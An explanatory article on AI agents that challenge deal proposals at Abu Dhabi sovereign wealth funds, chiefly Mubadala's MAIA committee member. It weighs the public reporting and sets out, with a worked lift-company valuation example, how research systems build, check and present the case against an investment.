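# The AI agents that challenge investment proposals at an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund

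## What was disclosed in Sharjah in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Maria Sanchez told the Sharjah Investment Forum about AI agents used by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The agents examine deals that the fund's staff propose and produce arguments against going ahead. Sanchez was senior vice-president for AI product delivery at Inception, a company in the Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence group G42, and spoke on a panel with a manager from Microsoft. Her description reached the public through one news outlet, the Arabian Post. Little else about the system is public.

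### The fund, the committee and the agent

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned body that invests public money, which in the Gulf comes mostly from oil and gas. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has more than one. The best known is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which holds shares, bonds, infrastructure, private equity and property (Khan, 2026, *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme*). Some purchases are routine, such as shares bought to track a stock market index. There is more to debate about a stake in an unlisted company or an airport, because the sums are large, each purchase is a separate decision, and the fund may be unable to sell for years. Sanchez's "deals" were most likely of this second kind, though the reports don't specify.

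At most large funds, two groups handle such a purchase. A deal team finds the opportunity, studies the business and works out a price. It then asks for approval in an investment proposal, which sets out the team's reasons, its valuation and the risks it sees. The investment committee, a group of senior people in the fund, reads the proposal, questions the team, and approves, amends or rejects the deal. Committee members rarely have time to redo the analysis, so they rely on a proposal written by people who have often spent months on the deal and want it approved. An objector with no stake in the deal might correct for this bias.

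An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that has a goal, tools and data, and carries out several steps without a person prompting each one. Given an investment proposal, a chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent can open the valuation spreadsheet, look up the company's accounts, change an assumption, recalculate and write up what it finds.

Suppose a deal team wants to buy part of a port operator and assumes that cargo will grow by 6% a year. An agent whose task is to argue against the proposal might find that the port's cargo grew by 3% a year over the past decade. It could recalculate the port's value at that rate and warn the committee that the fund would be overpaying. This example is invented. None of the Abu Dhabi agents' objections to real deals are public, so their actual work may be cruder or much more sophisticated.

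G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres and AI systems. Inception makes G42's AI products for businesses and governments, and appears as Inception42 in reports from mid-2026 onwards. Microsoft has held a minority stake in G42 since 2024.

### The panel

The Sharjah Investment Forum is an annual event in Sharjah, the emirate next to Dubai. Gulf News reported in *Sharjah Investment Forum to explore adaptive economies* that Sharjah's office for foreign direct investment organised the ninth forum with the UAE Ministry of Investment, for 14 and 15 October, under the theme "Building Adaptive Economies". Al Bayan's *Sharjah gathers investors from 60 countries to build more resilient economies* (2026) put attendance at 10,000. The organiser's job is to attract foreign investors, and speakers at such an event have a strong incentive to present local technology at its best.

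The fullest available account of the panel is *Experts from Microsoft and Inception* (2026), published by Al Bayan, an Arabic-language daily in Dubai. It gave the session's title, in translation, as "Strengthening economies' capacity to adapt to agentic AI". "Agentic AI" is the industry's term for systems built out of AI agents. Sanchez spoke alongside Rima Samaan, who manages AI and enterprise solutions at Microsoft's UAE business. Kunal Devnani, a partner at the accounting and consulting firm EY, moderated. Samaan's and Devnani's names are transliterated from Arabic, and they may spell them differently.

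Most of what Al Bayan reported from the stage was general. Samaan cited a Microsoft study that ranks the UAE first in the world for AI use among working-age people. She argued that organisations should move from using AI to speed up daily tasks to redesigning whole procedures so that agents carry out part of them. Sanchez said a team can build a prototype in a few hours, but an application that a large organisation can rely on takes much more work: connecting systems and data, testing security, deciding in advance how to measure accuracy, and training staff. Both speakers wanted people to remain responsible for decisions.

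In the forum's closing recommendations, officials and experts called for faster adoption of AI, with controls to ensure that it is reliable and overseen by humans, according to Al-Ittihad's *Sharjah Investment Forum calls for localising production and adopting AI* (2026).

### How far to trust the reports

Al Bayan and the Arabian Post are the only two outlets known to have covered the session. Al Bayan confirms that the panel took place, who sat on it, and that the speakers discussed how agents can support investment decisions, but it does not describe a wealth fund's system. Of the two, only the Arabian Post reports that agents at a fund argue against deals.

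A subheading in Al Bayan's article lends that claim some support. The passage on Sanchez is headed "AI reviews investment decisions", but the paragraphs beneath it cover prototypes, testing and the gradual extension of an AI system's powers, and don't mention investment. Most likely, somebody wrote the subheading for a longer text and then cut the remarks it referred to. If so, Sanchez probably did talk about AI that reviews investment decisions, much as the Arabian Post reported. The subheading is weaker evidence about what the system does, because "reviews" could also describe software that summarises proposals, scores them or checks them for missing documents, without arguing against a deal.

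The two reports may also share a source. Al Bayan's article has no named reporter. It went online at 18:49 on the day of the panel, six minutes after the paper's piece on the forum's opening, and it ends with a paragraph praising the forum's guests and aims. These features are typical of an article adapted from an organiser's press release. If the Arabian Post worked from the same release, the two reports count as only one source. That is a guess, which could be confirmed or refuted by the release itself, a recording of the session or a longer report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

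Sanchez works for a company that sells AI systems, and she was describing one to an audience of possible customers. She seems unlikely to have invented the fund, because Abu Dhabi's investment world is small, G42 depends on its good relations there, and some of the people listening would have been in a position to know. She could more easily have overstated how far the system has got, and that would be harder to catch. A vendor could say that agents "examine deals" whether they run on every proposal the committee sees or have only been tried on a dozen old ones. Her own warning about the gap between a prototype and a working product is a good reason to ask which of the two she meant.

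Neither Al Bayan's article nor the Arabian Post's summary answers that question. They also don't give a start date, the number of deals the agents have examined, or any results, such as a proposal that the committee turned down or changed because of an agent's objection. Neither names the product. The obvious guess is (In)Alpha, software that Inception sells for investment decisions, but neither account connects it with the fund.

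### Which fund it might be

The fund is also unnamed. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund many readers will think of first, has an AI member, MAIA, on its investment committee, but that doesn't show it is the fund described. An AI committee member may not have the job of opposing deals, and a fund could buy agents that challenge proposals without giving any of them a seat.

ADIA is also a candidate. In late November 2026, six weeks after the panel, its board reviewed how the fund's departments develop and use AI, as Al Bayan reported in *Expanding AI in the work of Abu Dhabi Investment* (2026). The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, wrote on X that the board had discussed wider use of AI and its role in developing the fund's tools for analysis and investment management, with better decisions as one of the aims. Al Bayan's report doesn't mention Inception, Microsoft or agents that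 object to proposals. But it is evidence that a second large Abu Dhabi fund is using AI in investment work, which makes it harder to assume that Sanchez meant Mubadala.

### Whether Microsoft and G42 deployed the agents

The headline claim is that Microsoft and G42 have deployed the agents at the fund. The evidence for G42's part is indirect but reasonable. Sanchez is in charge of delivering Inception's AI products, and her remarks read most naturally as a description of one of them.

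There is much less evidence of Microsoft's involvement. Samaan shared a stage with Sanchez, but the remarks that Al Bayan attributed to Samaan concern national statistics on AI use and the redesign of office procedures, not a fund. Forum organisers often put people from different companies on one panel, so a shared panel does not show that the companies built something together.

The headline is plausible because the two companies work together elsewhere. In July 2026 G42 announced that Inception42 would collaborate with Microsoft to move AI agents from experiments into daily operation, as Al Bayan reported in *Inception42 and Microsoft collaborate to move AI agents into live operation* (2026). They had already hosted an event for business leaders the previous December. The agenda, IDC's *Leading with Insight*, lists Sherif Tawfik as Microsoft's chief partnership officer for G42, a title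 that suggests more than a passing relationship. But this evidence concerns the partnership in general and doesn't show that Microsoft was involved at a wealth fund.

The word "deployed" also leaves Microsoft's role unclear. Microsoft might have helped design the agents, or it might only rent out the computers they run on, as it does for many organisations without their systems being joint projects. It might also have no part in the system at all. The public record is consistent with all three possibilities.

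Microsoft is not the only American company with a link to Inception. Inception42 has a five-year partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Ashish Koshy, described to Nawfal (2026) in *The chief executive of Inception 42*. Under one agreement, Inception42 will connect OpenAI's models to the data and operations of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Koshy said the partners had also announced cooperation on investment, but he was speaking three weeks after the Sharjah panel and could have meant something other than a fund's investment committee. In the ADNOC agreement, another company supplies the language model and Inception fits it to the customer's data. If Inception built the fund's agents in the same way, their model could be from OpenAI or another company, and a headline that credits Microsoft and G42 might leave out the model's supplier.

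## Mubadala's AI committee member and similar systems elsewhere

Mubadala appears to be the only Abu Dhabi fund that has publicly described how an AI argues against its deals. Its executives call the AI MAIA (pronounced "Maya") and describe it as a member of the investment committee. If the agents Maria Sanchez described in Sharjah are Mubadala's, she probably meant MAIA. Otherwise, MAIA is still the most similar system that any user of such a system has discussed.

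The fund's assets reached $385 billion in 2025, and it invested 143 billion dirhams (about $39 billion) that year, according to Arab News' *Mubadala AUM rises 17% to $385bn on strong long-term returns* (2026). Much of its money goes into unlisted companies, infrastructure, property and private loans.

Almost all public information about MAIA comes from Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and his deputy, Waleed Al Muhairi. Both attend the committee's meetings, so they have seen the AI at work. But they described it at conferences and to reporters, where executives tend to be imprecise and want their fund to look advanced.

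### From co-pilot to objector

Al Mubarak announced the AI member in December 2024, at a conference in Abu Dhabi run by the Milken Institute, an American think tank. He had set the committee's first meeting of 2025 as the deadline for including it. He called it a "consultative co-pilot" that would help with analysis and due diligence (the checks a buyer makes on a business before paying for it) and offer a perspective on every decision. *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025* (Kamel, 2024) reports that it would not take part in the decision itself "for the time being". Al Mubarak also said that it had "the Mubadala DNA". He didn't explain this, but presumably he meant that its developers had given it the fund's own records and rules.

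Few investors were trying anything so ambitious. For a white paper, Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX and the consulting firm Bain had recently surveyed 30 private equity firms that together managed $3.2 trillion. Only 2% of the managers expected AI to create significant value in 2025, though 93% expected moderate to substantial benefits within three to five years. Most of the AI then in use was meant to save staff time, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms*, an article written from Mubadala's point of view.

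By April 2025 the AI was attending meetings, and Al Mubarak told a forum in Washington that he no longer went to any investment committee without it. *Abu Dhabi AI chief bullish over future investment* (Pasquali, 2025) reports that the AI had no vote and that he said Mubadala would decide "at some point" whether to give it one. This is the latest known statement about a vote. Mubadala's executives have since talked freely about the AI and would probably have mentioned a vote if it had gained one, but none has said outright that it still lacks one.

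The first hint of an opposing role came in July 2025, at an energy and technology summit in Pittsburgh. The Circuit's *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh* reports that Al Mubarak described the "AI copilot" as a tool for challenging investment propositions, and said that both committee members and the teams pitching deals dealt with it directly. His wording leaves open whether the agent questions the teams or the teams consult it while preparing their answers. The Circuit took the teams to be external, but the quoted words fit Mubadala's own deal teams just as well. That seems the more likely reading, because a fund would be wary of letting a seller talk to software with access to the fund's own estimate of a fair price.

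Al Muhairi gave the fullest accounts in January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He told Bloomberg (2026) in an on-stage interview that the AI had started at the level of an associate, a fairly junior investment professional, who could write good summaries. It had since "matured", and committee members now told it to "argue against what the team is putting in front of us". He said much the same in The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests*, where he explained that "the AI now presents the argument to not do something."

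The dates in these accounts don't quite match. In Davos, Al Muhairi said that Mubadala had created the agent over the previous nine months, so work would have begun in about April 2025. But according to Al Mubarak, the agent was already at every meeting by then, and in July he spoke of almost a year of implementation. Al Muhairi's account of its progress is also hard to date. In December 2025, according to the transcript of the Milken Institute's *Navigating the Crosscurrents* (2025), he said the AI was "right now" at about the level of an early-stage associate. A month later, he said it had grown from that level.

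Mubadala may have replaced a first version in the spring of 2025 and added the opposing role towards the end of the year, or both men may have been speaking from memory. The new role may not have taken much engineering, because a capable language model will argue against almost any document when told to. It is harder to get arguments that are both correct and new to the committee, and changing the model's instructions doesn't guarantee either.

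In December 2026, Cabral (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala develops AI 'Super Brain' to boost decision making* that Mubadala would introduce a searchable platform in 2027 to bring together more than 600,000 deal documents. If MAIA can search the platform, it could compare a new proposal with the fund's past deals, including those that went wrong, but no public statement connects MAIA to the platform. The plan suggests that the fund's deal records were still scattered almost two years after MAIA's first committee meeting, which would have limited what MAIA could look up.

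### The path of a proposal

Mubadala's Investment Committee sets policies and guidelines and reviews proposed investments. A second committee, the Investment & Business Planning Committee, which Al Muhairi chairs, approves transactions up to a financial threshold, according to his Milken Institute profile, *His Excellency Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi*. Larger deals presumably go to the Investment Committee. The executives connect the AI only with the "investment committee", so the AI may never review smaller deals.

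Suppose a deal team wants Mubadala to buy the port operator from the earlier invented example. Al Mubarak originally planned for the AI to help with due diligence, while the team is still studying the business, but none of the later accounts describes it doing so. The earliest well-documented step in which it is used is when staff give it the finished proposal, which Al Muhairi calls an investment memo.

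MAIA then summarises the memo and checks the valuation. Al Muhairi told Bloomberg that it reports whether the "football field" is right. This is bankers' slang for a chart in which each horizontal bar shows the range of values given by one method of valuing a company. For the port, a comparison with the share prices of similar companies might give $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion, and a forecast of its future cash might give $2 billion to $2.6 billion. If the team proposes to pay $2.5 billion, only the upper end of the forecast range supports the price. A team that wants its deal approved can also inflate a range by comparing the port only with companies whose shares are expensive. Checking the chart could catch both problems.

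It is unclear how precise the check is. Al Muhairi told The National that its purpose is to see whether the fund is "in the right ballpark". Such a test would catch a price that is far too high, but it might easily miss one that is 10% too high, which would still be a costly mistake on a $2.5 billion purchase.

If Al Mubarak's account from Pittsburgh still holds, the deal team also interacts with the agent at some point. It would help to know when, because a team that hears the objections a week before the meeting can correct its forecast or renegotiate the price, but it can also prepare a smooth reply. If the team first hears them at the meeting, the committee gets a less rehearsed answer, but probably a less accurate one.

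In the meeting, members talk to MAIA aloud and no longer need to type. MAIA also argues against the proposal at this stage, though Al Muhairi's two accounts from Davos differ slightly on how that happens. In one, members tell the AI to argue against the team. In the other, the opposing case "gets run", as though it were a standard step. If members have to ask for it, they may not bother when they already like a deal, which is when an opposing case would be most useful. A standard step would avoid that, though people learn to skim a document that arrives every time.

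The team responds to MAIA's objections, and the committee members make the decision. As far as outsiders know, MAIA has no role in the decision beyond its comments. Al Muhairi credited it with helping the committee "curate the right type of discussion and disagreements", which is a claim about the quality of the debate rather than the decision. Neither executive has said whether the minutes record the AI's objections, whether the team must answer each one, or whether anyone checks years later which ones came true.

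### Its mistakes and its value

Al Muhairi told The National that MAIA "doesn't get everything right". His remedy was to keep giving it more information. He gave no example of an error, so it isn't clear whether the AI tends to misread figures, raise trivial objections or miss important ones. More information might help it catch the objections it misses but do little to fix the other two problems.

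He offered no figures for its benefits either. Mubadala hasn't disclosed what it spent on the system, but when asked whether it was worth the money, he laughed and said it had "more than earned her keep". He also said it had made Mubadala a better investing institution. He had sounded more cautious a month earlier at the Milken Institute's conference, where he divided the fund's use of AI into three waves: office work such as recruitment and legal documents, then the committee member, and finally AI that would make Mubadala a better investor. He said of the last, "I don't think we have the tools yet".

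Al Muhairi's two remarks can be reconciled if he thinks that MAIA improves the committee's discussions but doesn't yet help the fund pick better investments. In that case, its documented benefit is that an experienced member finds the discussions better. His opinion carries some weight because he has sat through the meetings, and he would hardly have volunteered to Bloomberg that the AI is "not incredible yet" if he were only trying to impress. But memory is an unreliable way to judge whether the discussions have improved. He recalled with pleasure that MAIA will sometimes "throw out a zinger", and a striking objection is easier to remember than a dozen dull or mistaken ones, even if those took up more of the committee's time than the good one was worth.

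Mubadala's financial results can't show whether MAIA has helped. The fund reported an average return of 10.7% a year over the five years to the end of 2025, but MAIA was in use for only the last of those years, and the deals it challenged in 2025 may take most of a decade to succeed or fail. A better measure would be the number of proposals that the committee rejected or repriced because of something the AI found, but neither executive has given that number.

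### Whether MAIA is the system described in Sharjah

The obvious reason to think so is that MAIA does what Sanchez described, for an Abu Dhabi fund. Mubadala also invests in G42, which gives it a reason to buy from the company. On 2 November 2026, less than three weeks after the Sharjah panel, Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI had signed an agreement to apply AI to investment analysis, the search for opportunities and risk assessment. This is almost certainly the investment cooperation that Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, mentioned that month. The agreement is also the most direct known link between Inception and the investment work of a named Abu Dhabi fund.

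It is unclear, however, whether the agreement started the work or extended it. Companies often sign a public agreement to extend work they are already doing, and if that happened here, Inception may have been supplying Mubadala well before October. If the work began with the signing, Inception had no such system running at Mubadala when Sanchez spoke, and she must have meant another fund. The report doesn't mention MAIA or agents that argue against proposals, so it doesn't help settle the question.

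The other evidence is also weaker than it looks. Any fund with an AI system might naturally think of telling it to attack a proposal, and after Al Muhairi's interviews in Davos other funds had an example to copy. As for the shareholding, Al Mubarak has described G42 as the UAE's "national champion" in AI, according to a Milken Institute transcript (2025), and a company with that standing is a natural supplier for every state fund in Abu Dhabi.

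ADIA may be closer to G42 than Mubadala is. ADIA's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, also controls G42, according to *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024). ADIA's board discussed wider use of AI within weeks of the panel. ADQ, another Abu Dhabi state investor, or its successor could also be the customer, though no evidence points to it in particular.

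Mubadala's executives haven't said who built MAIA, which would be a useful clue. Al Muhairi told Bloomberg that "we" created it, and told the Milken audience that the fund was working with unnamed partners on AI for private investments. If the customer was Mubadala, Sanchez's silence about it is also puzzling, because the fund had been publicising its AI for almost two years and naming it would have been good advertising for Inception. Inception may have needed permission to use Mubadala's name, as suppliers often do, and Mubadala may have wanted the credit for itself.

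Mubadala is the best single guess, mainly because it is known to have an AI system that challenges investment proposals, but the guess could easily be wrong. A statement from either company that Inception built MAIA would come close to confirming it, as would a recording of the panel in which Sanchez mentioned a seat on the committee or an AI that members talk to aloud. If Mubadala named a different builder, or ADIA announced its own agents from Inception, the guess would look much less likely.

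### AI in other boardrooms

In February 2024, before MAIA, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the UAE, gave an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer's seat on its board. IHC said the system would analyse decades of business data, financial information and market trends, assess risks and monitor compliance with rules. It attends board meetings but may not vote. Elbahrawy reported no measured benefit, but the system was only just starting.

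Aiden Insight and MAIA both sit with senior people, and neither has a vote, according to the latest known statements, but their tasks differ. Aiden Insight observes a board, which oversees the whole company, and it can stay quiet when it monitors risk and finds nothing wrong. When members tell MAIA to oppose a deal, it has to argue against it even if the deal is good. That makes MAIA less likely to let a weak proposal pass unchallenged, but the mere existence of an objection is not evidence against a deal, so members have to judge each objection on its merits.

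IHC's system is also relevant to the Sharjah headline. G42 and Microsoft backed it, so they had supported an AI for senior decision-makers in Abu Dhabi more than two years before Sanchez spoke. This makes it more plausible that they worked together at a wealth fund, but IHC isn't a wealth fund, and its observer could have come about quite differently.

Before either system existed, Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, used an algorithm called VITAL. One of the firm's managing partners said it helped the board make more "logical decisions". As with MAIA, the evidence that it worked was the opinion of someone who had chosen to use it.

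GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, reportedly has a "virtual investment committee". The name suggests a rehearsal in which software questions a deal team before the team meets the real committee. If so, the AI would be used earlier than MAIA, which presents its argument in the meeting, and the team could still change the price or drop the deal. The name doesn't show whether the software opposes deals or only comments on them, or whether it can hold a proposal back.

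Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, is less useful as a comparison because it keeps nearly all of the fund's money in listed shares and bonds. Al Muhairi said in December 2025 that AI is easier to apply in public markets because there is so much data, and that private markets are "a harder nut to crack". A listed company publishes its accounts and has a share price that changes by the minute, so an AI can test a claim about it against information from many independent sources. For a private asset such as a port, much of what the AI can read may have come from the seller or from the deal team whose proposal it is supposed to challenge.

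## How an AI agent builds the case against a deal

Neither Inception nor any Abu Dhabi fund has published the design of its agents that challenge investment proposals. When Bain & Company (2025) announced that it would offer Inception's (In)Alpha to clients, it listed "diligence insights" and "IC support" (help for the investment committee) among the product's uses but didn't explain how the software produces them. The best available guides are research systems whose builders have described them in detail. The procedure below combines parts of several, and the fund's own agents may work differently.

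The agent builds the case in seven steps. It reads the proposal, lists the claims on which the return depends, finds evidence for and against each claim, reruns the valuation with changed assumptions, writes the strongest case for refusing the deal, checks every figure and citation, and gives the result to the committee.

In an invented example, a deal team wants the fund to buy a company that maintains lifts in office buildings. The company earns $100m a year. The price is $1,000m, or 10 times yearly earnings, and the fund would pay it without borrowing. The team expects earnings to grow by 10% a year as the company expands into new cities, and it plans to sell the company after five years at 12 times earnings. The fund requires a return of at least 10% a year.

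### Reading the proposal and listing its claims

The agent starts with the investment proposal and the documents behind it: the valuation spreadsheet, the company's accounts, its main contracts and perhaps a consultant's report on the market. Many of these may be scans, which software has to turn into text and tables before the agent can search them. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system that does this for a Greek fund that invests in young companies. The system downloads a company's filings from the national business registry, extracts the text while preserving the layout of tables, and condenses the accounts into standard figures such as revenue and total liabilities. It records the source document and page number for each figure, so that a person or program can find the original.

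A model may overlook details when it reads hundreds of pages at once. The usual remedy is to store long documents in pieces and retrieve only those relevant to a question. *FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits financial reports at paragraph breaks where possible and at sentence breaks otherwise, which makes it less likely that a figure is separated from its explanation.

A common mistake at this step is to take information from the wrong place in the right document. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on listed companies from official filings. The errors included figures taken from the neighbouring row of a table. One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, also wrote 132 times that a company hadn't disclosed a figure that was in the documents. If an agent challenging a deal made this mistake,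 it would accuse the deal team of leaving out something printed in the appendix, and the committee would have good reason to trust its next objection less.

The agent then uses the extracted text to list the few claims on which the return depends. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that argues for and against investing in start-ups, which probably makes it the closest published relative of an agent that challenges private deals. The system starts with four broad questions, about the company's fit with the investor's strategy, its team, its product and its market. A language model splits each question into narrower ones suited to the industry. An agent answers the narrowest first and uses those answers for the broader ones. For the lift company, the agent might split the question of whether earnings will grow by 10% a year into how many new contracts the company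 can win, how many customers leave each year, and whether the company can hire enough engineers.

The list is more useful if every entry has the same form. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents had to give the evidence for each claim, the assumptions behind it, their confidence in it and what would prove it wrong. The lift company's growth forecast might carry a note that it fails if fewer than 90% of customers renew their contracts. Somebody can then look up the renewal rate before the meeting.

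The agent can easily miss an assumption that nobody has put into words. A proposal may spend ten pages on growth without mentioning that it assumes the fund will buy the company at 10 times earnings and sell it at 12, because that assumption is in a single spreadsheet cell. Agents may also give the most attention to the topics with the most material. In Bae and colleagues' tests, market questions accounted for 15.5% of the available facts and 15.3% of the facts cited in the arguments, and the other topics matched almost as closely. Such balance is worrying in an objector, since the fact that should stop a deal may appear on a single page.

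### Looking for evidence on both sides

For each claim, the agent searches for evidence for and against it, and records the source and date of each finding. It can compare the growth forecast with past accounts, and the planned sale price with what buyers have paid for similar businesses. Suppose it finds that the lift company's earnings grew by 6% a year over the past five years, and that three similar companies recently sold for 9 to 11 times earnings.

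The agent has to search for evidence both for and against the deal, because an agent told to object will find a lawsuit, an unhappy customer or a cheaper rival even in a good deal. The committee can judge such a problem better if it also sees the evidence on the other side.

Private companies make the search harder. According to *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), data on them are sparse and scattered, and investors traditionally choose comparable companies by coarse criteria such as industry and location. Such loose criteria let an agent, like a deal team, pick the comparisons that suit its case.

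When a search finds nothing, a language model may make up a plausible figure. To prevent this, Alexandrou and Pramatari's system searches the business registry, then commercial databases, and writes "Not Found" in place of the figure if both fail. They give no measurements of how well the rule works, but it is easy to apply and lets readers see where data are missing. An agent that argues against a deal also needs a rule against treating missing data as evidence for its case. It may find no proof that customers will renew only because nobody gave it the contracts.

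### Rerunning the valuation

The agent now takes the deal team's spreadsheet, replaces the assumptions that the evidence has weakened, and recalculates the return. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, because a language model can produce a wrong answer that looks right. *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of the asset manager BlackRock, gave its valuation agent a calculation tool and monitored whether the agent used it.

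In the lift example, the return depends on how fast earnings grow and on how the sale multiple compares with the purchase multiple. If *g* is the yearly growth rate and *r* the yearly return over five years, then:

1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) × (sale multiple ÷ purchase multiple)^(1/5)

On the team's assumptions, this is 1.10 × 1.037, or 1.141, a return of 14.1% a year. Most of that comes from growth, and the rest comes from the higher sale multiple. The agent then tries the company's past growth rate of 6% and a sale at 10 times earnings, the middle of the range for similar companies. The formula leaves out any cash the company pays its owner before the sale. Including that cash would raise all four returns.

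| Yearly growth in earnings | Sale at 12 times earnings | Sale at 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,933m, or 14.1% a year | $1,611m, or 10.0% a year |
| 6% | $1,606m, or 9.9% a year | $1,338m, or 6.0% a year |

Changing either assumption alone lowers the return by about four percentage points, to almost exactly the required 10%. But the two assumptions are linked, because buyers pay high multiples for companies that they expect to grow quickly. If earnings grow by only 6% a year, a sale at 12 times earnings also becomes unlikely, and the fund should expect a return closer to 6.0%. If growth reaches 10% and only the multiple disappoints, the fund still earns what it requires. The deal therefore depends mainly on growth, and the higher multiple provides a margin for error. An agent that tested one assumption at a time would report 10.0% and 9.9%, and the committee might conclude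 that the deal is safe enough.

The agent can also work backwards from the required return. If the company sells at 12 times earnings, growth has to be at least 6.1% a year. At 11 times it has to be 7.9%, and at 10 times the full 10%. Members can compare these thresholds with the company's record without accepting the agent's forecast over the team's.

Agents have done badly at this kind of analysis on their own. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 24 agents to build complete valuation models from three years of a company's accounts. The agents defined free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after a company has paid for its operations and investments) correctly in 98% of cases. But only 9% of the valuation models passed the check for testing changes in assumptions about the company's operations, such as its growth. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored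 53 out of 100 overall, above the average for finance students (43) but below the averages for junior (66) and senior (88) analysts. Newer AI models may do better, and a fund can tell its agent which assumptions to vary.

An agent should also treat any value it calculates as uncertain. Lu and colleagues compared models that professionals had built independently for the same companies and found a median difference of 25% in value per share. In the lift example, with 6% growth and a sale at 10 times earnings, the fund would earn its 10% if it paid about $831m. That is 17% below the $1,000m asking price, and professionals' valuations of the same company often differ by more. So the agent has better grounds for stating what has to happen to justify the asking price than for claiming that the company is worth $831m.

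These methods don't work for a company without earnings. *Beyond Cash Flows* (2026) points out that earlier published multi-agent investment systems are of little or no use on a deal for a biotechnology company with nothing to sell yet, because they value companies by their earnings and cash flows.

### Writing the objection

With the evidence and the recalculated returns, the agent writes the argument for refusing. A poor version would warn that the growth assumptions look aggressive and that market conditions at the time of sale are uncertain. This fits almost any deal, and the team can give an equally vague answer. A useful version for the lift company might read:

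> The forecast return of 14.1% a year depends on earnings growing by 10% a year, but they grew by only 6% a year over the past five years. If that continues, a buyer is unlikely to pay 12 times earnings, and a sale at 10 times would return 6.0% a year, below the 10% we require. I recommend refusing the deal at $1,000m unless the team can show signed contracts in the new cities that support 10% growth. If growth does reach 10%, the deal earns the required return even with a sale at 10 times.

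The members can check every number here, and the team knows what it would have to produce. The last sentence weakens the case for refusing, and an agent told only to write the strongest case may leave it out, so the fund has to ask for it.

Some agents state their assumptions clearly. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared AI reports on companies with those of professional analysts. Google's Gemini scored highest on the treatment of assumptions, above even the professionals, while OpenAI's research agent scored lowest of the AI systems.

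An agent's arguments can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate, a failure that is harder to see. Bae and colleagues' system criticises, scores and rewrites its arguments in repeated rounds, keeping those with the highest scores. More rounds brought higher scores, but the system's ability to pick out successful start-ups peaked at two rounds and then declined. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated share portfolios. More detailed instructions raised the average score for the agents' reasoning from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1, but across 210 runs that score had almost no correlation with the portfolio's return (0.03). A fund that selects its agents by how well they argue may get more persuasive objections without getting better at spotting bad deals.

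### Checking it and handing it over

Before the committee sees the objection, a separate program should compare each figure and citation with its source. Luo and colleagues' software does this for memos. It splits a text into claims, finds the matching passage in the filings for each one, and confirms that the claim and the passage refer to the same company, period, unit and accounting definition before comparing the numbers. It also recalculates growth rates. It then labels each claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unresolved, except opinions that no document could settle.

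The program has to match periods and definitions first because two accurate figures can still make a misleading comparison. An agent that compares the lift company's earnings of $27m for one quarter with its $100m for the previous full year will report a collapse that never happened. Agents also confuse related terms, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow.

Every figure needs checking, not just a sample. In Luo and colleagues' study, the filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such claim. The software also makes mistakes, as human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 flagged contradictions they examined. A person should therefore look at a flagged claim before deleting it.

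The check's bigger weakness is that it can only compare the objection with the documents. If the agent writes about an event after the accounts closed, the software may find nothing that contradicts the claim and mark it as unresolved. If the seller's accounts overstate how many customers renew, an objection that quotes them accurately will pass.

The checked objection then goes to the committee, ideally as one page with the evidence attached. MAIA presents its argument aloud, while Alexandrou and Pramatari's system emails a formatted report. Zhao and colleagues log everything their agents write to each other, so people can review the reasoning and overrule the conclusion.

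Details tend to disappear as text passes from one agent to the next. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a game of telephone, and has most of its agents exchange structured reports instead of chat. In the lift example, a careless summary could turn a 6.0% return under two stated conditions into an "expected return of 6.0%", a forecast the agent never made. The opposite mistake is to send the committee 30 objections without ranking them by importance, because members may never get to the one about growth.

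### One objector, a debate or a panel of specialists

The simplest design is to give one model all the documents and tell it to object to the deal. Waleed Al Muhairi describes members telling MAIA to argue against the team, which fits this design, though Mubadala may use several agents behind the scenes. A lone objector costs little to run, and no other agent can soften its argument. But no agent defends the deal either, so weak objections go unanswered until the deal team responds in the meeting. None of the research teams mentioned here has tried a lone objector on real investment proposals.

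A debate removes some of the weak objections earlier. In TradingAgents, analyst agents report on a share's price patterns, news, public mood and the company's accounts. A "bull" agent then argues for buying and a "bear" agent argues against, over a set number of rounds. A facilitator agent reads the exchange, decides which side won and records that side's view for the agent that trades. This suits automated trading, but an investment committee wants to hear the argument against a deal even when the bear loses. The facilitator should therefore sum up both sides and leave the verdict to the committee.

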